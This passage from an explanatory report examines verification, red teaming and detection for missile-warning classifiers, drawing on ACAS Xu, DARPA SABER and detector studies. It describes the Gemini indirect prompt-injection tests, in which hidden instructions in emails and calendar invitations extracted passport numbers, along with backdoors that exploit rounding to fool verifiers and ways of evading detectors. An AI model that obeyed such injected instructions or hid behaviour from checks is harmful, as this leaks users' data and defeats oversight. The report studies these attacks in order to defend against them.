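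Fink and colleagues also found that attacks on the processed data could correspond to signals the monitors could never produce. Some feasible attacks fooled the classifier over several consecutive time windows, so waiting for the next reading would not always have exposed them. The researchers relied on attacks instead of formal proofs because the software rescales each window by its own average and spread, which verification tools need special methods to handle. A warning system that rescales its sensor data similarly would be hard to verify for the same reason.

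Public evidence on infrared and radar classifiers comes mostly from tasks other than missile warning. Much of the radar research uses MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of military vehicles, and most attacks on those classifiers alter the image files. Researchers have fooled infrared pedestrian detectors with real objects, including boards of small light bulbs and patterned clothing, but at short range. There appears to be no public test of a missile-launch classifier against physical deception. A defense ministry could run such tests in secret by flying its own rockets and decoys past its own sensors, but it would have to guess at any decoys an enemy had kept hidden.

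## What verifying the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks taught

A robustness certificate covers inputs close to one recorded input. *Formal verification* can cover a much larger stated set, which may include situations nobody has recorded. It proves mathematically that a network's outputs satisfy a written property for every input in that set. One of the most studied examples is a group of small networks that compute how drones should avoid other aircraft.

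The networks belong to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading and speed, and the drone's own speed. The network has 300 neurons, the units that calculate its weighted sums, and it scores five possible instructions. One is "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and the others are left or right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on its previous instruction and the time left until the two aircraft reach the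 same altitude.

### How Reluplex proves a property

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It relies on each neuron having only two modes. A neuron is "on" when its weighted sum is positive and "off" when the sum is negative and is replaced with zero. Once every neuron is fixed in one mode, the network reduces to weighted sums, and a standard technique called linear programming can determine whether any input in the set breaks the property.

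The toy missile network described earlier has one such neuron. It reports a missile when A − 2B is above zero, where A is brightness plus acceleration, and B is brightness minus acceleration, or zero if that is negative. For a track with brightness 0.6 and acceleration 0.5, interval bound propagation couldn't rule out a wrong answer when an attacker could change each feature by 0.2. Splitting the neuron into its two modes settles the question:

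- If B is on, the score equals 3 × acceleration − brightness. Its lowest value is 3 × 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.1.
- If B is off, acceleration is at least as high as brightness, and the score equals their sum. Its lowest value is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

Both values are above zero, so no change within the limit can hide the missile.

With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so nobody can check them all. Reluplex starts with trial values that may break the on-off rule for some neurons, then repairs those neurons one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 percent of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. The general problem is still *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case.

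Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying toward the drone. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead and flying in nearly the opposite direction. The drone must also be flying at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder at least 960. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours altogether.

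Other properties failed. For one, Reluplex found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, confirming a fault that simulations had already shown. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous instruction, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was in the property, which was stricter than the system needed.

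### Collisions the ten properties missed

Verifying the head-on property gives little assurance that the drone will survive. The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second. The system gives a new instruction once a second, and a turn of 3 degrees at that point can't prevent the collision, so the drone's safety depends on what the networks advised earlier.

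Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analyzed the networks and the moving aircraft together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed, in the system's favor, that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed every instruction exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other horizontally and at the same altitude, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision.

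Bak and Tran worked backward from collisions. They divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and the drone's last instruction. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They rounded those positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the networks on the results to find which would have produced the instruction that led to the collision. Then they repeated the process for each earlier second. If a chain of these steps reached back to a time when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, it described a complete encounter that ended in a collision. They then replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

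Bak and Tran usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow drone began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the aircraft still collided. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran point out that a system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

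A third case shows how much can depend on the way engineers represent an input. A few seconds before the collision, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the direction to the intruder passed from −180 degrees to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network received two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause of the collision.

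Random testing was much worse at finding these failures. Developers had evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size for level flight and another 100 for encounters with a shrinking altitude difference. They kept the ideal assumptions and drew speeds and directions at random from the whole operating range. Batches averaged 17.07 collisions in level flight but only 0.07 with a shrinking altitude difference, or about one in 21 million encounters. If those rare collisions occur independently, a batch has a 93 percent chance of containing none.

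The random tests were also misleading about when collisions happen. In 150 million level-flight encounters, every collision involved a drone flying at 452 feet per second or less. The backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Someone relying on the simulations might have concluded that a minimum speed of 500 feet per second would make the system safe.

Bak and Tran proved that a modified system was safe under narrower conditions. The modified system rounds its inputs before running the networks, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. For drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than an airliner cruises, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collisions. The proof failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and when they searched that range more finely, they found a collision at 964 feet per second with the original networks.

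They also proved, in about a minute, that the rounded system is safe when the drone always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. That proof is valid too, although the same networks cause collisions at other speeds. Anyone who reads that a network is "verified" therefore needs to know which inputs and operating conditions the proof covers.

### What verifiers can handle now

Programs that produce such proofs, called *verifiers*, have improved greatly since 2017. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests them on networks from many fields. For each question, a verifier must either prove a property or find a counterexample before time runs out. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three verifiers answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit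 of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had run out of time on several of the same questions.

The table gives the 2025 results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, for networks of different sizes.

| Network's task | Inputs | Parameters | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Unanswered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
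| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Classifying photographs (vision transformers) | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Classifying photographs (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

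These figures can't be read as rates for typical images. The organizers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tests removed questions that a simple method could answer, leaving harder ones. Some of the VGGNet16 questions let only one pixel change, which helps explain why the verifier could answer all 18 for such a large network. The vision transformers were small but contained calculations that are harder to bound. Most of the photograph questions concerned small changes to one image, so the proofs have the same limits as the certificates described earlier.

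Verifiers can also be wrong. One 2025 test used 50 questions with hidden counterexamples, so a reported proof probably meant the verifier had a bug. The verifier CORA reported 18 proofs, and NeuralSAT reported 12. Over the main group of tests, the organizers counted 2 wrong or unsupported answers from CORA and 5 from NeuralSAT under a strict rule for accepting counterexamples. When they allowed for tiny rounding errors, the counts rose to 20 and 17. SobolBox had 437 under the looser rule, but it relies on sampling, and its developer acknowledges that its "proofs" aren't guaranteed. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

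A defense ministry could protect itself against bugs in the verifier by requiring it to write out its proof, so that a much simpler program could check each step. Katz and colleagues listed this among their plans in 2017, and Kaulen and colleagues describe it as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such checks may become more important as verifiers get easier to write. In two months, researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build the verifier that came second in the next competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

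### When the computer runs a slightly different network

A correct proof can still fail because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Processors and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders, so one network can give different answers on two machines. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, in which the order makes no difference.

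Reluplex itself rounds its calculations, because exact arithmetic would make it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the result but doesn't guarantee that it's correct.

Attackers can exploit the difference. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found input changes that fooled a network even though a verifier had declared it robust to them. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding errors to hide a backdoor, a harmful behavior triggered by a chosen input, from the verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect how the computer orders and rounds its calculations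 and change their behavior in response. These networks fooled every verifier tested. The backdoor attacks require someone to tamper with the network before verification, so they matter most if an enemy has an agent among the network's developers or suppliers.

Results can also differ between machines without any attacker. In 2025 the competition's organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore require each counterexample to stay exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organizers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to mark another verifier's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues accept that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every machine.

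For a warning model, engineers could require a proof that holds even if every score is off by more than the largest possible rounding error. If the model has few enough possible inputs, they could instead run it on all of them, using the same hardware and software as the warning center. They would have to repeat the work after any update that changed how the computer did its arithmetic.

### Nobody has written down what an attack looks like

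The people who verified ACAS Xu had advantages that the developers of a warning model would lack. They could compare the networks with the original table, describe the aircraft's motion with a few equations, and define a collision as a distance in feet. They also didn't have to defend against an enemy. Bak and Tran note that the system can clearly be unsafe if the intruder is faster than the drone and maneuvers with hostile intent.

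A suitable property for a warning model might be "if the image shows a missile attack, report one", but a verifier would need that condition written as a formula over the thousands of brightness values in an infrared image. Nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that show an attack. If someone had one that a computer could apply quickly, it would itself be a perfect detector, and there would be little need for the network. An attack is even harder to define than a launch, because it depends on what the rocket carries and where it is going. For example, the rocket launched from Norway in 1995 was for research.

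Engineers could still write partial properties. For example, they might take an image of empty background and require the network to report a launch whenever any square of 3 by 3 pixels becomes at least 0.3 brighter. This would directly test for the excessive invariance described earlier, in which a model still outputs "no launch" after a plume appears. The proof would cover plumes of that shape and brightness against that background, but not an enemy who had a dimmer plume or waited for a different pattern of clouds.

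Other useful properties compare two inputs. A *monotonicity* property, for example, might require that a brighter plume never receive a lower missile score than an otherwise identical dimmer one. That requirement would be wrong if decoys burn brighter than missiles, because a good classifier should then sometimes lower the missile score as brightness rises. The competition's original language for writing properties couldn't directly describe two runs of the same network, but the version introduced in 2026 can. That year's tests included 50 questions about the ACAS Xu networks in a set named for monotonicity.

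Verifiers can also work with generative models, as some of the certificates described earlier do. One competition test combined a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images with another that generates those images. The combined network had only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Six of the seven verifiers solved all 60 problems about it. A similar test for missile warning could generate images of plumes from a few numbers for brightness, position and cloud cover. Like those certificates, the proofs would cover only scenes that the generator could produce.

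### A model small enough to check completely

The success with ACAS Xu suggests building warning models that read a few physical quantities instead of whole images. If a model reads five features of a track, such as speed, altitude and acceleration, and rounds each to one of 100 levels, it has 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible inputs. A computer that ran the model a million times a second could check them all in under three hours. This would work for any kind of model, because the check only requires running the model.

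The number of combinations grows so quickly, however, that with ten features the same computer would need about three million years. Northrop Grumman's track software uses dozens of features, so engineers couldn't check it this way unless they removed most of them, which might let more false tracks through. Verifiers may help with models between these sizes. The sentence classifiers in the 2025 competition had 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 questions about them within 20 seconds each. But the networks were very small, and the questions covered only limited regions of the possible inputs. More than half of the answers were counterexamples, so the verifier was more useful for finding faults than for showing that there were none.

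Even when engineers can check every input, they still have to decide which answers are right. They have no reference table for missile warning, but they could use physics, perhaps by requiring that the model never reject a track that climbs above 100 kilometers while still accelerating. This guarantee is stronger than a certified radius in one respect, because it holds however much the track differs from those in the training data. To get around it, an enemy would have to change the missile's flight, perhaps by using an engine that burns out below 100 kilometers, or make the system measure the flight incorrectly. Changing the flight could reduce the missile's range or payload.

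A complete check would also expose strange behavior that nobody had thought to prohibit. Engineers could plot the model's answers across speed and altitude and look for isolated patches where it rejects a track but accepts all similar ones. Some patches might be harmless, like the repeated turns in ACAS Xu, but engineers would be reviewing the model's actual behavior instead of guessing at it from a sample of tests.

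### Who guarantees the features

A model that takes speed and altitude as inputs relies on other software to calculate them from infrared images. That software has to find bright spots, link them across successive images into a track, and estimate the object's motion. A single infrared satellite measures the direction to a rocket's plume but not its distance, so the software needs a view from another satellite or an assumption about the rocket's path to estimate altitude and speed. An enemy who knows the assumption could choose a path that violates it.

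Suppose engineers have proved that the model accepts every track with a measured speed above 2 kilometers per second. If the tracking software's speed measurement can be off by up to 0.3 kilometers per second, the proof covers only missiles whose true speed is above 2.3. If an enemy can use bright lights or decoys to cause an error of 1 kilometer per second, the proof covers only missiles whose true speed is above 3. If the tracking software never creates a track, the model never runs, so the proof offers no protection.

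Using a neural network to extract the features would bring back the difficulties of verifying an image classifier. A conventional program would be easier to inspect, and engineers could try to prove that it follows its equations. They could also reduce some errors by representing a direction with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly, instead of an angle that jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Requiring two satellites to agree on a plume's position would make some false measurements harder to produce, although both satellites would see the same decoy.

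To complete the argument, engineers would need a limit on how wrong the measured features can be while someone is trying to deceive the sensors. Bak and Tran could assume this error was zero, but a warning center would have to establish the limit by experiment, using real sensors and people trying to fool them.

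## What a red team can and cannot show about a hostile state

A *red team* attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. For a warning system, it could measure how much decoys and bright lights distort the sensors' readings, and attack the warning model itself. The Pentagon has used red teams against the ordinary software in its weapons for years but has much less experience attacking machine-learning models in the field.

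### How a military red team works

Before a test, the owner and the red team agree on what the team may attack, how much it will know, how long it has and what counts as success. The team looks for a way in, tries its attacks, and reports which ones worked and how much harm they did.

The most detailed public plan for testing military AI with a red team comes from SABER, a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow self-driving ground vehicles on their way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance.

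The team may print patterns that confuse a camera, interfere with sensors, corrupt the data used for retraining, or break into a network and steal the model's parameters. It may not take over a vehicle's steering directly, because the program covers only attacks on the AI. The call for bids rules out giving the team passwords or a copy of the model in advance. DARPA's companion document, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), says the exercises will try several levels of access, from "white-box", in which the team can see inside the model, to "hidden-box", the most restricted.

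DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness, or ARTE, with the formula

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights. If each weight is one third, a quick, cheap attack that halves performance (T = C = 0.2) scores 3.3, while a slow, expensive attack that cuts performance by 90 percent (T = C = 1) scores 1.4.

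Those weights suit a battlefield, where attacks that need few resources are likely to be common. A state preparing a nuclear strike would care mostly about P, and with all the weight on P the two scores become 2 and 10. DARPA lets the weights vary with the setting, so a test of a warning model could put all the weight on P. But the red team could still try only attacks that fit its own schedule and budget.

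### Where the Pentagon's programs stand

DARPA's earlier program, GARD, worked on defenses. DARPA (2019) said at its launch that existing defenses protected models only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD supported two public tools, a test environment called Armory and a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. DARPA (2021) said Armory lets researchers run their defenses against known attacks and vary the scenarios. These tools make tests easier to repeat, but a defense that passes those tests may still fail against an adaptive attack. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

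SABER is supposed to find out how well attacks work outside the laboratory. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations gave researchers complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. A printed pattern that fools a model in a laboratory may fail outdoors because of glare, weather or camera angle. But real conditions also give an enemy more places to attack. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argued that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and training data around it.

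In February 2026, DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract with BAE Systems and said more could follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the program's 24 months began with that contract, the first exercise started around June 2026 and the program will end in early 2028. No results appear to be public. DARPA's *SABER* page still describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". SABER doesn't cover missile warning, but some of its methods may be useful there because its vehicles carry thermal cameras and probably radar.

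### What earlier weapon tests found

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's tests of ordinary computer security in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It reported that testers playing the enemy took control of major weapon systems relatively easily and operated largely undetected. Between 2012 and 2017, they routinely found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development. In one case described by OODA Loop (2018), two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day.

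FedScoop's *Weapon systems widely vulnerable to hacking, GAO report says* reports that program officials told GAO their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) quotes GAO's warning that the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total because testing was limited. The tests didn't involve attacks on machine learning and can't show how often such attacks would succeed, but they do show that a program office's confidence in its own system is weak evidence of security.

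Bastian had named the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the Pentagon's operational tests, as one of SABER's partners. The office has since lost staff. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its workforce and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO (2026) reported in June that DOT&E officers feared the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. DOT&E was overseeing 173 programs in 2025, and the cuts had limited its capacity to do so, according to Legis1's summary of the GAO report.

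The Pentagon is also under pressure to move faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. A late program has a reason to shorten its red-team test, and a shorter test is more likely to produce a clean result.

### What a hostile state can do that a red team can't

A hostile state can spend much longer on an attack than a red team can. If 20 people attended all four week-long experiments in a SABER exercise, they would spend about one and a half person-years there, although contractors would also prepare attacks between experiments. A state could assign 40 experts to one warning model for five years, a total of 200 person-years.

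A hostile state could steal the model, or rebuild it from stolen training data and records of its own missile tests. The owner can allow for this by giving the red team the model, its code and its training data. Limiting the team's access makes the test more realistic only if the state fails to obtain these secrets. If a team without access fails, that is poor evidence of what would happen after a theft.

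A hostile state could build copies of the infrared sensors and test decoys on them, using rockets it was going to launch anyway. The red team may have the advantage of using the real sensors, but it may not be able to use the best methods of attack. DARPA excludes techniques classified above SECRET from SABER, while a state could use its most secret techniques against a warning model.

When a red team reports an attack, engineers can try to fix the weakness, but a hostile state can keep its attack in reserve and use it once, so the defenders have no earlier case to learn from. The state risks losing the attack while it waits, because the defenders may retrain the model or replace a sensor, and the state may be unable to check whether the attack still works without revealing it. Frequent, unannounced updates would increase that risk, but the red team would have to test each new version.

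Red teams also depend on their own country's intelligence about the enemy. Intelligence agencies can tell them about known missiles and decoys, and how foreign officers are likely to plan an attack. If the agencies have misunderstood those plans, even a skilled red team will probably rehearse the wrong attack.

Nobody can rehearse a real nuclear attack. A country can fly a few of its own missiles past its own sensors, but it can't stage hundreds of launches from another country's silos and submarines. Officers who know they are in an exercise may also behave differently from officers who think they have minutes to live. Feeding a simulated attack into the working system is dangerous, and the false alarm of November 1979 began that way. A red team would therefore need a separate copy of the warning center, and its results would depend on how realistic the simulated data was.

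### Five expert-years against two hundred

Suppose a red team spends five expert-years on a warning model and finds no attack that works. If experts find attacks at a constant average rate, then by the rule of three the red team can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 3/5, or 0.6, attacks per expert-year. If the rate were that high, a hostile state that spent 200 expert-years could expect to find 120 attacks.

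This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But a much lower rate would still be enough for the enemy to find an attack. If the true rate is one attack per 20 expert-years, the red team has a 78 percent chance of finding nothing, while the enemy can expect to find ten attacks and has about one chance in 22,000 of finding none.

Suppose the owner wants 95 percent confidence that the enemy has at most a 5 percent chance of finding even one attack. The discovery rate would have to be below about 0.00026 attacks per expert-year. To show this, the red team would have to spend about 11,700 expert-years without finding an attack, or 58 times the enemy's effort.

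The assumption of a constant rate could be wrong in either direction. If experts tend to find the easiest attacks first, the rate falls over time, and 120 is too high. If the enemy's experts learn as they work, steal the model halfway through or get better AI tools for finding attacks, the rate rises, and 120 may be too low. The calculation also assumes that the two sides' experts are equally skilled and have the same access, which the red team can't check because it doesn't know who is working for the other side.

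### How repeated attacks improved Gemini

A red team can do more for security if it keeps attacking while engineers improve the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this with its Gemini language models. The red team hid instructions in emails and calendar invitations to trick the model into sending private information, such as the user's passport number. At least one of the team's three main methods succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in every setting against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defenses. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

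The researchers then used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. They tested it with 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. These had worked 92 percent of the time on the older model but worked only 18 percent on the new one. The researchers then designed new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best attack from each method obtained a passport number.

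| Where the instructions were hidden | Attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar invitation | Tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar invitation | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar invitation | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

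Tree search develops several versions of an instruction and keeps the most promising. The actor-critic method uses one AI model to write an instruction and another to suggest improvements. Beam search adds random text and keeps whatever makes the attack more likely to work.

The attacks' average success rate across the six tests fell from 89 to 42 percent, so the training helped. But tree search still almost always worked with calendar invitations, which the researchers had left out of the training data. If they had tested only the old attacks, they would have thought the model much safer than it was.

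A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information reduced the 94.6 percent figure to 6.2 percent. Shi and colleagues cautioned that the warning probably suited their simple tests and might work less well against more complex attacks. They also used the same attack methods in training and testing, so they couldn't measure the protection against other methods. They concluded that nobody could claim the model was truly robust, because nobody could list every possible attack.

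Google had been running such tests on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models became much more capable over that time, but their resistance to these attacks did not improve to match, and more capable versions were sometimes easier to fool. So the owner of a warning model shouldn't assume that a more accurate version is also harder to deceive. The attacks' success rates don't apply to warning models, partly because Google's testers could query Gemini thousands of times, which an enemy could not do with a secret model.

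### What red teams do well

Red teams are good at catching flaws that take little effort to find. If a flaw takes one expert-year to find on average, a red team that works for five expert-years has a 99 percent chance of finding it. If a flaw takes 100 expert-years on average, the same red team has only a 5 percent chance, while an enemy with 200 expert-years has an 86 percent chance. Fixing the easily found flaws still protects the system against weaker enemies and forces a strong one to work longer.

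A red team can also help an owner choose between designs, as long as it adapts its attacks to each one. Shi and colleagues compared adaptive attacks with reused ones in 24 combinations of defense and attack method. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16, but the reused attacks did better in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defenses misled the search for new attacks, much as hidden gradients do. Testers should therefore run both kinds and judge each design by its worst result.

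The strongest conclusion a red team can reach is that a model is not robust. If a contractor claims that no decoy of a certain size can fool its model, one successful decoy of that size disproves the claim. The result is useful even if the red team had more access than a real attacker would, because officials can then decide whether secrecy is enough protection.

### What a clean report means

If a red team finds nothing, its report shows only that the team, with the access and methods it had, found no working attack on one version of the model in the time it spent. Officials could reasonably add that the model probably has no easily found flaws of the kinds the team looked for. If the team spent five expert-years, they could also quote the upper limit of 0.6 working attacks per expert-year for similar experts working under similar conditions. They couldn't use any of this to calculate the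 probability that a hostile state would fail.

The owner could make a red team's report of no flaws more informative by secretly planting flaws in some copies of the model. If the red team found 18 of 20 planted flaws, its failure to find any others would be stronger evidence that there were none than if it had found only three. But the owner's engineers could plant only the kinds of flaws they had thought of, and a hostile state might find other kinds.

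## Whether hostile or unfamiliar inputs can be detected

If nobody can show that a warning model resists every attack, its owner might settle for knowing when not to trust it. A second program, the *detector*, would examine each input, flag suspicious ones and pass them to people. Some detectors look for adversarial examples, while others look for *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are unlike the model's training data, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Against deliberate attacks, a detector's job is not much easier than the model's, even though the detector doesn't have to work out the right answer.

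### What detectors measure and how attackers satisfy them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. With full access to both the classifier and the detector, they evaded all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only with simple images. The basic method was to include the detector in the attacker's calculation. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

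‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + d(x′))

The first term keeps the change small. ℓ stays large until the classifier gives the attacker's chosen wrong label, d stays large until the detector accepts the input, and c sets the balance. If the detector's score varies smoothly with the input, the attacker can follow the gradients of both the detector and the classifier.

The most direct kind of detector is a second network trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones. One such detector caught 98.5 percent of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

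A *density* detector measures how close an input lies to the training examples that share its predicted label, using the network's internal values instead of pixels. An attacker can evade it by moving the input toward a region where training examples of the wrong category are densely packed. For CIFAR-10 photographs this step was unnecessary, because the altered image scored as more typical than the original 80 percent of the time. For digits, the average L2 change had to rise from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice it.

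A *reconstruction* detector compresses an input into fewer numbers, rebuilds it and measures the error. A program trained only on ordinary inputs should rebuild strange ones badly. An attacker can include this error in the quantity he minimizes, searching for an input that is misclassified but still rebuilds well. None of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested used this method, but one was similar. It described each image as a mixture of standard patterns and looked for unusual amounts of the rarest ones. They found that it mostly detected changes to the borders of the digit images, which are nearly always black until an attack alters them. An attacker could evade it by leaving the rare patterns unchanged. A detector for infrared images might depend on a similar quirk of one sensor.

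Other detectors look for disagreement among models. One classified each input 30 times, switching off random neurons each time, and flagged the input if the answers varied. It still caught 60 percent of the altered images in the first attack against it. Carlini and Wagner then searched for changes that fooled many versions of the network at once, each with different neurons switched off, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 photographs had to be about five times larger than before, though they were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken.

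A detector can also check whether the answer stays the same after small changes to the input, such as blurring. The attacker then needs an input that produces the same wrong answer with and without the blur. One of the ten methods blurred each image before classification. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of neighboring pixels, so the attacker could treat it as another layer of the network and needed no larger changes than he did without the blur.

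Keeping the detector secret did little to stop attacks in one test. Attacks designed on a substitute, trained on different images from the same collection, still fooled the defended network 98 percent of the time. A foreign government would probably have less suitable data for training its substitute.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason for these failures. Suppose a detector is robust to changes of size ε. That means the system accepts and correctly labels the original input, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε of it. Anyone who has this detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust to changes of size ε/2:

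1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use the label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts.
3. Use the label of whatever the search finds.

If the attacker moved the input by no more than ε/2, the search must find an input that the detector accepts, because the original is within reach and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered one, which is at most ε/2 from the original, so it lies within ε of the original. Since the detector also accepted it, its label must be correct.

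This method can check whether a detector's claimed results are believable, but the search could take impossibly long for a real network, so it isn't a practical way to build a classifier. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75 percent against L2 changes of up to 2.9, which implies a slow classifier with 75 percent accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30 percent accuracy. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of the detectors' designers had tested them only against fixed attacks.

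The proof also works in reverse, so a robust classifier can be turned into a slow detector that is robust to changes twice as large. The earlier plume example shows where the factor of two comes from. The two images were 0.9 apart, so a model that had to classify every input could be robust to changes of at most 0.45 around both images. A model that could reject everything in between could be robust to changes of almost 0.9 around each. It couldn't reach 0.9, because a change that large turns one genuine scene into the other.

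Despite the theorem, a fast detector might still exist if a slow classifier is much easier to build than a fast one, though Tramèr saw little evidence of that. The proof also depends on a measure of size in which two small changes can't add up to a large one. Patches don't meet this condition, because two small patches in opposite corners of an image make a combined change that only a patch nearly as big as the image could cover. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether decoys and bright lights are easier to detect than to classify.

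### Learning to recognize the unfamiliar

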